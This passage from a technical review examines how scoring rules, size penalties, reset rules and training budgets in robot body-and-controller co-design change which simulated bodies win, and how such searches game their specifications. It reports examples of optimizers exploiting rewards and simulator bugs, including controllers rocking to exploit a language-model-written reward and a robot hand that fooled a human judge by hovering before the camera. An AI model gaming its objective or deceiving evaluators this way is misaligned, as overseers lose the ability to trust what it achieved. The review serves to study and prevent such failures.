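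The published figures contain at least one apparent error. A method called Eureka changes only the reward, so its Ant should have the same volume as the human design. It does in three of the Ant tasks, but in the plain Ant task the volume calculated from the figures is 60% smaller. This does not affect the comparison between RoboMoRe and the human designs.

It is hard to tell whether the small robots could be built. Fang and colleagues show pictures of the final bodies but do not list their dimensions. Their instructions to the language model describe the Ant with ten numbers that only have to be positive, so there was no minimum thickness. They retrained one winning Ant with weaker and stronger motors, and another on ordinary ground, hills and snow. They report that both did well, but they report no test of whether a limb would bend or break.

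The volumes allow a rough estimate of the increase in stress on the limbs. If the Half-Cheetah shrank evenly, each dimension is now about 23% of the original. If its limbs kept their length, they are about 11% as thick. The 24 numbers that describe its body do not include motor strength, so the motors can still apply the same torque. Stress rises steeply as a limb gets thinner, so the stress at full torque would be about 77 times the original in the first case and 680 times in the second.

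These bodies are not clearly degenerate. They score well on what Fang and colleagues set out to measure, and there is no evidence that they broke a law of physics. But if the simulated limbs would break under the force of their own motors, an efficiency 41 times as high is a poor guide to how much material a real robot would need. A minimum limb thickness based on strength would settle that. Repeating the tests with a shorter time step would also be worthwhile, because very small robots were the ones that gained from contact errors in Cheney and colleagues' work with soft cubes.

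A search can also produce very small limbs when the score has no size term. *Debate2Create* (2025), which presents a rival system, retested RoboMoRe and Bayesian optimization with a score that depended only on distance from the starting point. Both scored close to zero on the Hopper and Walker tasks. The best Hopper from Bayesian optimization had a thigh 0.03 units long, and the Walker's legs were thicker than they were long. These bodies respected every limit but often could not stand. Being small did not raise their scores, and the search had failed to find anything better.

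### How much performance a smaller body may lose

The formulas differ in how much performance a robot can lose when its size is halved and still come out ahead.

RoboMoRe's score divides the distance a robot travels by its volume, so a robot with half the volume can lose up to half its distance without scoring lower. This is true at every size, so the pressure to shrink never weakens. A robot scaled down by half in every direction has an eighth of the volume, and it scores higher than the original if it covers more than an eighth of the distance. The search stops shrinking the body only when a smaller one can hardly move, or when it reaches a preset limit.

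Halving the leg area always adds 0.69 to Ha's factor. Starting from the original legs, this raises the factor from 1 to 1.69, so the smaller body scores higher if it earns at least 59% of the larger body's reward. Starting from legs at 8% of their original area, the factor rises from 3.53 to 4.22, and the smaller body has to earn 84%. The required share rises with each further halving but never reaches 100%, so this formula doesn't set a minimum size either.

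A third option is to require a minimum performance and choose the smallest body that meets it:

$$\min_{\omega} A(\omega) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(\omega) \geq R_{\min}$$

Here $A(\omega)$ is the size of body $\omega$ and $R(\omega)$ is the reward it earns with its best controller. This rule comes closest to what Ha said he wanted. It lets the search shrink the body even if the reward falls, as long as the reward doesn't drop below the minimum. Early in the search, when no body meets the requirement, the rule doesn't rank the bodies that fail, so the designer needs another score for that stage. The search also tends to end with a robot that barely meets the requirement and may fail on slightly rougher ground.

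The fourth option is to subtract a separate penalty:

$$R(\omega) - \lambda A(\omega)$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of material in points. If the original legs cost 100 points, halving them saves 50. Halving legs that are already down to 8% saves only 4. Even a body with no legs at all could save no more than the whole penalty, so it is not worth giving up hundreds of points of walking to get there.

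The table gives the scores of Ha's three flat-ground walkers under several rules, which shows how much the choice of rule matters. Leg area is measured as a fraction of the original.

| Rule | Original legs (100%) | Legs at 33% | Legs at 8% | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 347 | 359 | 323 | 33% |
| Reward × (1 + log of area saving) | 347 | 757 | 1,139 | 8% |
| Reward ÷ area | 347 | 1,088 | 4,038 | 8% |
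| Smallest legs that score at least 300 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 8% |
| Smallest legs that score at least 340 | Pass | Pass | Fail | 33% |
| Reward − 100 × area | 247 | 326 | 315 | 33% |
| Reward − 200 × area | 147 | 293 | 307 | 8% |

The table shows only which way each rule pushes the design, because a real search would find new bodies and not just choose among these three. The smallest legs start to win once the penalty is set above 144 points. A designer who uses a minimum or a penalty has to decide how to weigh walking against material. With the ratio and the logarithm, that tradeoff is built into the formula, and it may not be the one the designer would have chosen.

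RoboMoRe could also have added a minimum to its ratio by requiring each robot to do at least as well as the human design. This would have excluded the winning Half-Cheetah and Walker and kept the other six.

No version of these rules addresses thin limbs. Optimization already favors them, and any score that penalizes volume strengthens that tendency, so such a score must be combined with a rule that limits stress.

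### Charging the design stage alone

Most of these formulas give one number for the whole robot, but the body and the controller do not need to share it. *Efficient Morphology-Control Co-Design via Stackelberg Proximal Policy Optimization* trains two policies. One builds the body in a series of design steps, and the other then learns to move it. The reward for the design policy is

$$J_{\text{design}} = \text{reward for the design steps} + \text{reward for moving}$$

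while the controller receives only the reward for moving. Material costs go into the first term as a negative reward.

This separation can affect how the robot moves if a fall ends the episode early. For any one body, a fixed weight penalty is a constant, like the starting height in Krčah's first jumping score, so it doesn't change which controller is best. A penalty applied at every time step can, because its total depends on how long the episode lasts. Suppose a heavy robot gains 1 point per time step for walking and loses 2 points per time step for its weight. It then has a net loss of 1 point for every step it stays upright, so unless the fall itself carries a large penalty, its controller scores best by falling over at once. A single penalty at the design stage doesn't create this incentive.

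Keeping volume out of the controller's reward does not determine how far a body shrinks, however. RoboMoRe also did this, and seven of its eight robots ended up with less than 3% of the volume of the human-designed body.

The Stackelberg paper tested a penalty on a crawling robot. It charged the design policy for the number of body parts and for total mass, and compared three penalty levels:

| Penalty level | Performance | Number of parts | Mass |
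|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,048 | 16.4 | 1.71 |
| 1 | 7,893 | 13.7 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 6,825 | 8.3 | 0.94 |

At the highest level, the robots had 45% less mass, half as many parts and 38% lower performance. They were compact, with shorter limbs and fewer outer branches, but they did not shrink to the near-zero size that the ratio would have rewarded.

The middle row is odd because performance falls 29% while mass falls only 7%. The paper does not state how it scales the penalty. If the penalty is in the same units as performance, the original body would lose about 18 points at level 1 and still score around 11,030, while the body the search chose would score about 7,878. In that case, the search did much worse than keeping the original body, and saving material does not explain most of the lost performance. BodyGen, an earlier method that the paper uses for comparison, shows a similar drop, from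 9,099 to 6,531. Scoring the unpenalized robots under the penalized objective would show whether the penalty made such a large loss unavoidable or just made the search harder.

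## 2024 to 2026: training and test rules that change which body wins

Changing how long the controller trains, how long each episode lasts, or what happens when the robot falls can make a different body win, even if the reward, the simulator and the design space stay the same. The winning body may then suit the test better than the task. Unlike a size penalty, these choices change a body's score by accident, and papers often mention them only in a list of settings.

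The nested formula for co-design leaves this out. A real program computes something closer to

$$\text{score}(\omega) = R_{\text{test}}\big(\hat{\pi}_{\text{train}}(\omega),\, \omega\big)$$

where $\hat{\pi}_{\text{train}}(\omega)$ is the controller that a particular training procedure produces for the body $\omega$, and $R_{\text{test}}$ is the reward it earns under the rules of the test. When the procedure changes, some bodies lose much more than others.

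### One hundred bodies under three reset rules

In *Reset Dependence Is Embodied*, Qiu, Yang and Cygan (2026) measured how much the reset rule matters. They used 100 robots that earlier researchers had evolved in the UNIMAL design space: 41 on flat ground, 37 on rough ground, and 22 while pushing a box across rough ground. They trained new controllers from scratch for all 100 robots on the same task, walking forward on flat ground.

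They trained each body under three rules. The standard rule ended an episode when the torso dropped below 20% of its starting height, and the strict rule ended it below 50%. Under the reset-free rule, a robot that fell had to get up or carry on from the floor until the 20-second episode ended. They used three random seeds for each combination of body and rule, which produced 900 controllers, each trained for 5 million steps.

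The reward for each step was roughly the robot's forward speed in metres per second, with no bonus for staying upright. The reset rule therefore changed which situations the controller practised, but not how each step was rewarded. Under the strict rule, a controller practised almost entirely in near-standing positions, while under the reset-free rule it could spend much of its training on the floor.

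Qiu and colleagues then gave all 900 controllers the same 20-episode test, with each episode ending at the standard threshold. They ranked the bodies by average reward per step and compared the rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Training rules compared | Rank correlation | Expected from seed noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| Standard and reset-free | 0.72 | 0.91 |
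| Standard and strict | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Strict and reset-free | 0.21 | 0.89 |

The last column is needed because even two runs under the same rule rank the bodies somewhat differently. If rankings from single seeds correlate at $W$ on average, then a ranking averaged over three seeds has a reliability of

$$\frac{3W}{1+2W}$$

This comes to 0.85 for the strict rule and 0.93 for the reset-free rule. If the rankings under the two rules differed only by chance, they should correlate at about $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.93} = 0.89$. They correlated at 0.21, so most of the disagreement must come from the difference between the rules.

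A control experiment supports this. Qiu and colleagues retrained 60 bodies with a threshold so low that a fallen torso never reached it, which is effectively reset-free training. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the reset-free ranking, compared with only 0.44 for the strict ranking.

### Bodies that depend on being picked up

The next table gives each group's average reward per step. The last column gives the average of the individual bodies' losses compared with the standard rule, so it differs slightly from the loss calculated from the group averages.

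| Where the bodies evolved | Standard | Strict | Reset-free | Loss without fall resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 2.43 | 1.84 | 1.45 | 45% |
| Rough ground | 2.30 | 1.47 | 2.00 | 16% |
| Rough ground, pushing a box | 2.65 | 2.32 | 2.09 | 28% |

Of the first two groups, the flat-ground bodies do better under the standard rule, but the rough-ground bodies do better without resets. This matters for real robots because there may be nobody to stand them up after a fall.

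Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution on flat ground selected for speed from predictable positions, while rough ground exposed bodies to the awkward positions that follow a stumble. The results fit this explanation but do not prove it. Taller bodies also lost more without resets, and bodies with more limbs attached directly to the torso lost less. Starting height and limb count explain only part of the difference between the groups.

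Some of the 45% comes from the test itself. After reset-free training, the flat-ground robots dropped below the standard threshold in 61% of test episodes, which ended those episodes even if the robot was still moving. When Qiu and colleagues removed the threshold from the test, the losses fell to 36% for the flat-ground bodies, 5% for the rough-ground ones and 15% for the box pushers. Twelve flat-ground robots that walked at least 5 m after standard training covered less than 1 m after reset-free training when tested with the threshold. Without it, all twelve covered more than 1 m, and five covered at least 5 m. Travelling with the torso near the floor may be a failure for some uses of a robot and acceptable for others.

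The groups ranked in the same order under a second learning algorithm, tested on a sample of 24 bodies. However, when Qiu and colleagues tested fall rules on humanoid robots, they could not distinguish any effect from variation between random seeds. The large reordering has so far been found only in UNIMAL bodies.

### When lying down does not count as falling

A threshold set as a fraction of height does not work equally well for every body. Each torso in the study is a sphere with a radius of 0.1 m, so its centre is still 0.1 m up when it lies on the floor. With a starting height of $z_0$, the standard threshold can detect this only if

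$$0.2\,z_0 > 0.1 \text{ m}, \quad \text{so} \quad z_0 > 0.5 \text{ m}$$

The 28 shortest bodies start at 0.45 m or less, and their reset thresholds are 6 or 9 cm above the floor. They can lie down for the whole episode without triggering a reset, so the standard rule is in effect the reset-free rule for them. Their scores under the two rules differ by about 2% on average.

The strict threshold detects a torso on the floor but causes trouble at the start of each episode. The simulator places each robot with its lowest point 15 to 25 cm above the ground, so every episode begins with a short drop. A torso that starts at 30 cm has a strict threshold of 15 cm, so a 15 cm drop brings it to the threshold. That drop lasts about 0.17 seconds, which gives the controller eight or nine motor commands to get the legs underneath the robot and hold the torso up.

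With the motors off, 45 of the 100 bodies were below the strict threshold after one second. Most controllers learned to catch the drop, but for 11 bodies the episodes lasted 20 steps or fewer on average, which is 0.4 seconds. Ten of the 11 had evolved on rough ground. Without those ten, the rough-ground group's average under the strict rule rises from 1.47 to 2.01, so its poor result says little about how well rough-ground bodies walk. (The eleventh starts at 75 cm, and the drop does not explain why it fails.)

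These faults do not explain all of the reordering. The strict and reset-free rankings of the 72 taller bodies correlate at 0.26. Excluding the seven that had a run cut off at the start raises the correlation to 0.37, still far below what would be expected if the rankings differed only through seed noise.

Similar mismatches exist in widely used tasks. The original UNIMAL study sets the reset threshold for the 25 shortest bodies at half the radius of the torso. The Ant in Gymnasium, a standard collection of reinforcement learning tasks, has a torso with a radius of 0.25 m and a lower height limit of 0.2 m, so an Ant lying on its torso does not trigger a reset either. A programmer can notice and correct this once for a fixed body, but in co-design the optimizer can change the starting height and therefore whether the rule applies to a body, much as removing cubes changed the time step for Cheney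 and colleagues' soft robots.

### Choosing bodies by their worst result

Qiu and colleagues propose training each body under several reset rules and ranking it by its worst result. They tested this by comparing the top 5, 10 or 20 bodies, chosen by different criteria, with the best bodies for each rule. The table gives the share of reward that the chosen bodies kept under the rule where they did worst.

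| Bodies chosen by | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule only | 49% | 75% | 85% |
| Strict rule only | 91% | 88% | 77% |
| Reset-free rule only | 68% | 82% | 79% |
| Average of the three | 92% | 94% | 90% |
| Worst of the three | 92% | 93% | 91% |

Choosing bodies by their worst result under the three rules therefore loses at most 9% of the reward. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because Qiu and colleagues used the same scores to choose the bodies and to judge them. When they chose bodies with two of the seeds and judged them with the third, the bodies kept 83 to 85% of the reward. Choosing by the average across the three rules did nearly as well in both comparisons, so most of the benefit seems to come from using several rules rather than from taking the minimum.

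Retraining 20 finalists under two more rules, with three seeds per rule, takes 120 runs, or about 130 hours on one graphics processor at the study's typical 1.1 hours per run. An audit limited to the finalists cannot recover a good body that the search rejected early because of its reset rule.

A good worst result across the tested rules also does not predict how a body will do under an untested one. Qiu and colleagues checked this by leaving out one rule at a time, and choosing bodies by their worst result did not meet the targets they had set beforehand. This method can also carry over the faults of the harshest rule. The rough-ground bodies that failed during the initial drop score near zero under the strict rule, so they can never be chosen, however well they walk. The top ten by worst result contained eight box pushers, two flat-ground bodies and no rough-ground ones. Five of the eight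 box pushers were among the short bodies for which the standard and reset-free rules are the same, so they had faced two different rules instead of three.

### Short training and short episodes

With a fixed amount of computing time, a search can train many bodies briefly or a few thoroughly. Arza, Veenstra and colleagues studied this choice in *Co-Optimization of Robot Design and Control* (2024), using four co-design systems, including Evolution Gym and RoboGrammar. Each search used 8 million simulation steps and trained a controller from scratch for every body. They repeated each search 60 times.

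Training each controller on fewer episodes tended to produce simpler winning bodies, meaning bodies with fewer moving parts to control. The effect was clear in Evolution Gym and RoboGrammar and weaker in a system that builds two-dimensional robots from connected shapes. In a fourth system, which builds robots from cubes, the results varied too much to tell whether the effect was present.

The likely reason is that a controller learns to use six joints sooner than sixteen. Suppose a simple body reaches a score of 80 after 100 episodes and then stops improving, while a complex one has reached only 50 by then but would reach 150 after 1,000. A search that stops training at 100 episodes picks the simple body. That body isn't degenerate, and it may be cheaper to build, but the result doesn't show that the task needs only a few joints.

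Degenerate bodies did appear when Arza and colleagues cut episodes to a tenth of their normal length. The best RoboGrammar robots were large, could hardly move, and earned their reward "by just being long". In the system with two-dimensional shapes, the winning strategy was to stretch a limb as far as possible to the right. Both strategies defeated the purpose of the task, which was to travel.

A simple model shows why episode length matters. If a body gains a distance $G$ once, by stretching or falling, and then travels at speed $v$, its average speed over an episode of $T$ seconds is

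$$\frac{G + vT}{T} = v + \frac{G}{T}$$

Cutting the episode length $T$ to a tenth makes a one-off gain in distance add ten times as much to average speed. A robot that stretches 1 m and stops averages 0.1 m/s over ten seconds, well behind a robot that walks at 0.5 m/s. Over one second, the stretching robot averages 1 m/s and wins. The same arithmetic applies to Sims's falling pole, which gains distance by falling instead of stretching. It describes the stretching robots better than the long ones, because RoboGrammar's score is an average reward, which in principle should not depend on episode length. Arza and colleagues attribute the long robots to how RoboGrammar defines its reward and to its controller, which plans only a short time ahead.

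Retraining the winner fixes some of these problems. A search that used a quarter of the usual episodes per body and then trained the winner properly beat the standard search in three of the four systems, with no significant difference in the fourth. Retraining helped searches with short episodes much less, because a body selected for its length still has to walk in normal-length episodes.

Arza and colleagues also tried retraining every body that took the lead during the search, so that they judged each new leader with a well-trained controller. This worked better when the search gave each body very little training. With a small total budget, it wasted time because other bodies soon overtook the early leaders.

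### New bodies with old controllers

Many evolutionary searches avoid training from scratch by letting a changed body inherit its parent's controller, which fits a different body. Mertan and Cheney showed in 2024 that a search can lose good bodies this way. They took the bodies that had won with a fixed muscle rhythm in their Evolution Gym experiments and evolved controllers for them from scratch. In three of four settings, these robots beat robots whose bodies and controllers had evolved together.

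So better bodies existed, and the same kind of controller could use them. Mertan and Cheney also retrained controllers for the bodies that the joint search had found, but this brought no significant gain. The joint search had therefore done worse because it settled on worse bodies, rather than because their controllers were undertrained.

In a follow-up paper, *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, Mertan and Cheney (2025) mapped a small design space completely. The robots had to fit on a 3 × 3 grid in which each square could be empty or hold one of four materials. Of the $5^9$ (about 2 million) ways to fill the grid, 1,305,840 were usable robots. They evolved a controller for each one and recorded its best score as an estimate of what the body could do.

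They then ran three kinds of search 100 times each and checked where on the map each run ended. They counted a body as near-optimal if its score fell in the top 30% of the range between the worst and best scores, and only 308 bodies met that threshold.

| How the search keeps its options open | Runs that found a near-optimal body | Runs that ended one change away from a better body |
|---|---|---|
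| Protects recently started lineages | 17 | 78 |
| Keeps the best robot for each number of muscle and passive blocks | 22 | 38 |
| Shields newly changed bodies from competition | 13 | 57 |

In the runs counted in the last column, changing a single block would have produced a body with a higher recorded score. The searches tried such changes constantly, but the new bodies first scored far below what they could achieve, because the controllers they inherited did not fit them. Selection then removed them before their controllers could adapt. When Mertan and Cheney gave a search the recorded scores directly, it consistently found near-optimal bodies with half the population and a tenth of the generations.

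Older bodies have an advantage because their controllers have had more time to improve. Briefly training each new body would not remove this advantage, because among the best 1% of bodies, the ranking early in training had almost no relation to the final ranking. A search that compares good bodies at that stage therefore chooses among them more or less at random. Even the method designed to protect new bodies found fewer near-optimal bodies than the other two methods, although it also found the best robot overall. Mertan and Cheney note that they implemented this method differently from its original version.

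The same bias can help a degenerate body. Inheriting the wrong controller can take away nearly all of the score of a body that needs a precise gait, but a pole that only has to fall over scores well with any controller.

Some evidence also favours evolving body and controller together. For the five best bodies on the map, the best controllers had come from a joint search. Mertan and Cheney then evolved controllers ten times for each of these bodies, with the body held fixed, and for two of the five this was very unlikely ever to match the joint result. A controller that has worked in a series of different bodies may avoid dead ends that trap one trained only on the final body. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets the best of many joint runs against ten ordinary attempts. Still, it suggests that training from scratch can undervalue a body too.

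### RoboMorph and the speed of the head

Language models can propose bodies that differ from earlier ones in many ways at once, but someone still has to decide how to train and score them. *RoboMorph* (Qiu, Pałucki and colleagues, 2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to design robots from RoboGrammar's parts and assembly rules. The model proposed 32 robots in each of 50 generations, and reinforcement learning trained a controller for each robot. The best three robots served as examples in the next prompt.

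The score was the forward speed of the robot's head, defined as its frontmost part:

$$F = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{i=1}^{128}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{j=1}^{T_i} v_{ij}$$

Here $v_{ij}$ is the head's speed at step $j$ of test episode $i$, and $T_i$ is the number of steps before that episode ended. An episode ended early if the robot's height left the permitted range.

Because the score is divided by $T_i$, a robot isn't penalized for the time it loses after a fall. A robot that runs at 4 m/s for one second and then falls scores 4, while one that walks at 3 m/s for the full episode scores 3. Qiu, Yang and Cygan's reset-rule study had the same problem because it also averaged over the steps before a fall. As a check, they divided by the full 1,000 steps instead, and the loss for flat-ground bodies rose from 45% to 53%.

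A toppling tower could also exploit this score. The top of a rigid 1 m pole that starts with a three-degree lean takes about 1.1 seconds to reach the ground, so it averages 0.9 m/s. The average grows with the square root of the height, which gives 1.8 m/s for a 4 m pole. If the episode ended when the pole landed, this average would be its score. Averaging over a fixed time, as Sims did, would also count the time the pole spent lying on the ground.

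RoboMorph reports no degenerate winners. The best robot on flat ground had four short legs ending in unpowered wheels, and the best on ice had six legs spread wide for stability. Wheels were allowed and the task was to move forward, so rolling was a fair solution.

One of the four terrains had low beams hanging over the course. Tall robots hit them, which penalized tall bodies without a height limit or a change to the score. The winner on that terrain resembled the flat-ground robot but was lower and had shorter limbs. Unlike a height limit, a beam allows a tall robot that can crouch. But beams only affect robots that reach them, and the other three terrains had none.

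Qiu, Pałucki and colleagues ignored self-collisions during RoboMorph's search to save time, but they switched them back on for the final tests against RoboGrammar's winners, and their best robots still performed well. They also tested both sets of robots with two types of controller, because RoboGrammar had selected its bodies with a planning algorithm and RoboMorph with reinforcement learning. With either controller, RoboMorph's winners did better than RoboGrammar's on flat ground and ice and scored about the same on ridged ground. This makes it less likely that RoboMorph's robots won only because the test used the controller they had been selected with.

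### What a fixed score can and cannot catch

*Debate2Create* goes further and lets language models write the reward as well. One model proposes changes to the body, and another criticizes them and writes reward functions as program code. Each round trains controllers for four bodies with four rewards each, so a search of five rounds tests 80 combinations. Other models comment on the best result of each round, but they do not choose the winner. A fixed score does that:

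$$S = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} d_t$$

where $d_t$ is the robot's distance from its starting point at step $t$.

The models cannot change $S$, which prevents the simplest form of cheating. If each candidate were judged by its own reward, a model could win by writing one that gives high scores too easily. For example, a reward that gave 1,000 points for standing still could beat a reward for running, but a robot that stands still scores zero under $S$. In a milder, real example from the project, controllers exploited a training reward by rocking back and forth, and the model responded by adding a penalty for moving backwards.

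The written rewards still affect which body looks best, because they determine how well its controller learns. The project tested this by combining old and new bodies with old and new rewards. These are the values of $S$ for the one-legged Hopper:

| Body | Trained with the standard reward | Trained with the model's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Hopper | 4,183 | 5,383 |
| New Hopper | 3,677 | 6,257 |

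The standard body scores better in the first column, and the new body scores better in the second. All four numbers use the same fixed score, so fixing the score was not enough to determine which body was better.

The score also cannot be used to find its own loopholes. A robot that walks steadily to a distance $D$ over $T$ steps is on average $D/2$ from the start, so it scores $TD/2$. A tower that falls at once and lies with its torso at a distance $h$ scores nearly $Th$, provided the episode continues. The tower therefore needs to reach only about half as far as the robot walks to match its score. To match the standard Ant's score of 14,886 over 450 steps, the tower's torso would have to land about 33 units away, and the Ants in *Debate2Create* have legs only around one unit long. Their bodies are too small to exploit this loophole, but the score does not rule it out. The score also counts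 distance in any direction, so a robot that ran backwards would do just as well.

$S$ also does not measure whether a robot could exist. In one search, a parameter that sets the Ant's shin length grew from 0.34 to 0.62 while the score rose by 43%. Longer shins may well improve running, and nothing suggests that this Ant exploited a simulator error, but the score would have risen in the same way if the shins had been too weak to carry the body or if a contact error had pushed the robot along. The project acknowledges that its robots may exploit simulator errors, and that a fixed score "reduces this risk but does not remove it". RoboMoRe also used a fixed score, distance divided by volume, which selected tiny bodies.

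Using a different fixed score would also have changed which candidates won. *Debate2Create* compared $S$ with the usual reward for each of its five tasks. The candidate with the highest $S$ typically ranked in the top few percent by the usual reward, so the two measures are broadly consistent. But their top-ten lists shared only one candidate on average.

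## What these bodies show about specification gaming

Even a fixed score can have loopholes, so someone still has to judge whether a high-scoring body is a failure or a discovery. Some researchers blame such bodies on the designer's mistaken assumptions, while others admire the inventiveness of the search. Research on walking machines without motors suggests a third view, that a good body should use physics to produce its movement.

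### Mistaken assumptions and inventive searches

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an essay for the AI company DeepMind, describes a robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The arm earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block over. Krčah made almost the same mistake with his second jumping score, which creatures earned by turning upside down. In both cases, the designer assumed that the lowest part of an object would rise only if the whole object did.

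Krakovna and colleagues argue that exploits of simulator bugs have the same cause. In one of their examples, a simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They attribute this to "a failure of abstraction", because the task relied on false assumptions about the simulator's physics. The designer of a real traffic routing system might make a similar mistake by assuming that the software has no security holes. Such assumptions are often details that never occurred to the designer.

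This explanation fits most of the bodies well. Ha's reward relied on legs being roughly ordinary in length, and Cheney's simulator relied on small robots being safe to simulate in long time steps. But the explanation is easier to apply after a search than before it. Once something has gone wrong, a designer can nearly always name an assumption that failed, but beforehand there are countless assumptions to choose from. The explanation also fits the tiny robots of Fang and colleagues less well, because the researchers wanted robots that travel far for their volume and got them.

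Lehman and colleagues sort their 32 stories into four groups:

| Group | An example |
|---|---|
| The score was a poor measure of the goal | Sims's falling creatures |
| The search exposed a bug | Cheney's few-cube robots that sank into the floor |
| The solution exceeded expectations | The six-legged robot that walked on its elbows |
| The solution resembled something in biology | A soft robot with a gait like a horse's gallop |

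The galloping robot also came from Cheney's experiments. Its long, thin legs contained stiff material that supported them like bone, which they needed because the simulated material could bend, unlike the perfectly rigid legs of Ha's walker. The same research project produced both this sensible solution to a structural problem and a robot that moved by exploiting the floor. The groups classify results and give little information about how the search worked.

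Lehman and colleagues define a creative solution as one that is both original and effective. Ha's tower was original, but it was effective at earning points and not at walking, so whether it counts as creative depends on which of those goals matters. Krakovna and colleagues make a related distinction. An exploit can be a good sign to someone testing a learning algorithm, because the algorithm found a new way to achieve its stated objective, but it is a failure to someone who wants the blocks stacked. The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to, since the first is mainly about the power of the search and the second about the task.

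The four groups are more useful for deciding what to repair. A poor measure can be fixed with a different score or a narrower design space, and a bug with a better simulator. Very thin legs are harder to place, but their closest match is the impractically thick lens, which Lehman and colleagues put in the first group.

### Machines that walk without a controller

The roboticist Tad McGeer introduced the passive dynamic walker in 1990. Hoffmann and Pfeifer explain in *The Implications of Embodiment for Behavior and Cognition* (2012) that it has no motors, sensors or computer. It walks down a slope powered only by gravity. Each leg swings forward like a pendulum, and the gait depends on the lengths of the leg segments, the distribution of mass and the shape of the feet.

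Many researchers call this "morphological computation", meaning that the body takes over work that a controller would otherwise do. Müller and Hoffmann, in *What Is Morphological Computation?*, object that such bodies rarely compute anything in a useful sense, and prefer to say that a body can make control easier. Hoffmann (2025), in *The body is not there to compute*, calls the passive walker's movement "pure physics walking". *Softness is something you also need! Why compliance helps control* (2026) offers a way to measure the body's contribution. It compares a rigid system with a springy one that can reach the same states, and finds that springiness makes the low-energy states more likely.

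By these standards, the falling tower is almost an acceptable design. Like the passive walker, it gets its energy from gravity and needs hardly any control. Both also work only under limited conditions, since someone must first stand the tower upright and the walker needs certain slopes.

The tower uses much more energy for the distance it covers than the Cornell biped, a powered descendant of the passive walkers. When a rigid pole falls flat without sliding, every point on it drops as far as it moves forward, so the energy released, divided by weight times distance, is 1. Hoffmann and Pfeifer give a ratio of 0.055 for the Cornell biped, based on the work its motors do. With the energy of the tower's fall, a biped of the same weight could walk about 18 times as far.

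However, inefficiency does not make the tower degenerate. Honda's humanoid robot Asimo clearly walks, and its estimated figure of 1.6 is worse than the tower's. The more important difference is that the tower ends up on the ground and cannot repeat what it did, while a passive walker ends each step in a pose from which it can take the next one. The walker's gait can also absorb small disturbances, because its motion tends to return to the same cycle.

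Toppling over counts against the tower only because the task was to walk. A machine that had to reach across a ditch once could reasonably fall across it. Research on passive walkers shows that relying on gravity isn't a sign of cheating, but it doesn't settle which uses of gravity a designer should accept.

### Two questions that sort the cases

Two questions separate most of the cases. Would the behaviour survive correct physics? And would the designer accept it after seeing how it works?

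| Body | Would it survive correct physics? | Would the designer accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ha's tower | Yes, a sturdy pole falls the same way | No, the task was to walk |
| Few-cube robots that sank into the floor | No | No, Cheney's team changed the simulator |
| A very thin leg | Only if the material can bear the load | Possibly in an animation, but not in a robot if the leg would break |
| A large rolling ball | Yes | Not as a two-legged character, but perhaps as a vehicle |
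| The passive walker | Yes, people have built it | Yes |

Ha's rolling ball moves in a physically sound way, so a better simulator would not remove it. The designer would have to exclude it from the design space or change the score. A better simulator would remove the few-cube robots, but a new score for distance would probably leave them near the top as long as the floor kept adding energy to their motion.

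"Correct physics" has to mean the physics of the place where the body will be used. Lehman and colleagues describe an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a real chip to tell two signal frequencies apart. The circuit could not depend on simulator errors because no simulator was involved, but it worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on peculiarities of that chip. A robot leg optimized in one laboratory could likewise work only on that laboratory's floor.

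Specification gaming may be a matter of degree. A robot might get 90% of its speed from its muscles and the rest from an error in how the simulator handles contact. Correcting the error would slow the robot down without stopping it, and another body might take first place.

Whether a way of moving is acceptable depends on who is judging. Fang and colleagues consider rolling a good way for a heavy robot with short limbs to travel because it saves energy, and they want the reward to encourage it. Someone designing a two-legged game character would reject the same movement. Krakovna and colleagues write that desirable and undesirable surprises lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to tell them apart. Asking what the designer would accept is not an objective test either, but it forces the designer to say what the robot is for.

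Watching a robot may not reveal whether it is gaming its specification. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand, trained with human feedback, that hovered between the camera and an object, and the person judging it believed it was grasping the object. A video of a thin leg could also mislead, because a simulated leg that cannot break looks as sound as a strong one. The designer also needs to know the forces on the leg.

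A designer may also make the opposite mistake and reject a body merely because it looks strange. The researchers had thought the elbow-walking robot's gait was impossible, but accepted it after watching the video. Designers would be less likely to mistake a surprising design for a failed one if they wrote down the purpose before starting the search.

### What control over the body adds

The robot that hooked its legs together shows that a controller can game a task without changing the robot's design. But an optimizer that can also change the body can gain much more from an exploit. Turning over a Lego block raises its bottom face by only the thickness of one block, however well the arm learns to do it. Krčah's creatures could increase their gain by lengthening the pole that they turned upside down.

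The second difference is that the reward no longer applies to a single body. *Convergent Functions, Divergent Forms* (2025), a paper on co-design, writes the robot's next state and its expected total reward as

$$s_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, M) \qquad\qquad J(\pi, M) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,M}\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t r_t$$

where $M$ is the body, $\pi$ the controller, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ a factor that can give later rewards less weight. The body appears in both formulas. Someone who works with one body $M_0$ needs only to check that $J(\pi, M_0)$ ranks controllers sensibly. Co-design also compares $J(\pi_1, M_1)$ with $J(\pi_2, M_2)$. A reward can rank the controllers correctly for every single body and still rank the bodies wrongly, as Krčah's first jumping score did.

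The body can also change what the sensor readings mean. In Qiu and colleagues' reset-rule study, torso height is one of the controller's inputs. At a reading of 0.3 m, a robot that started at 0.3 m is standing, but one that started at 0.9 m has nearly collapsed.

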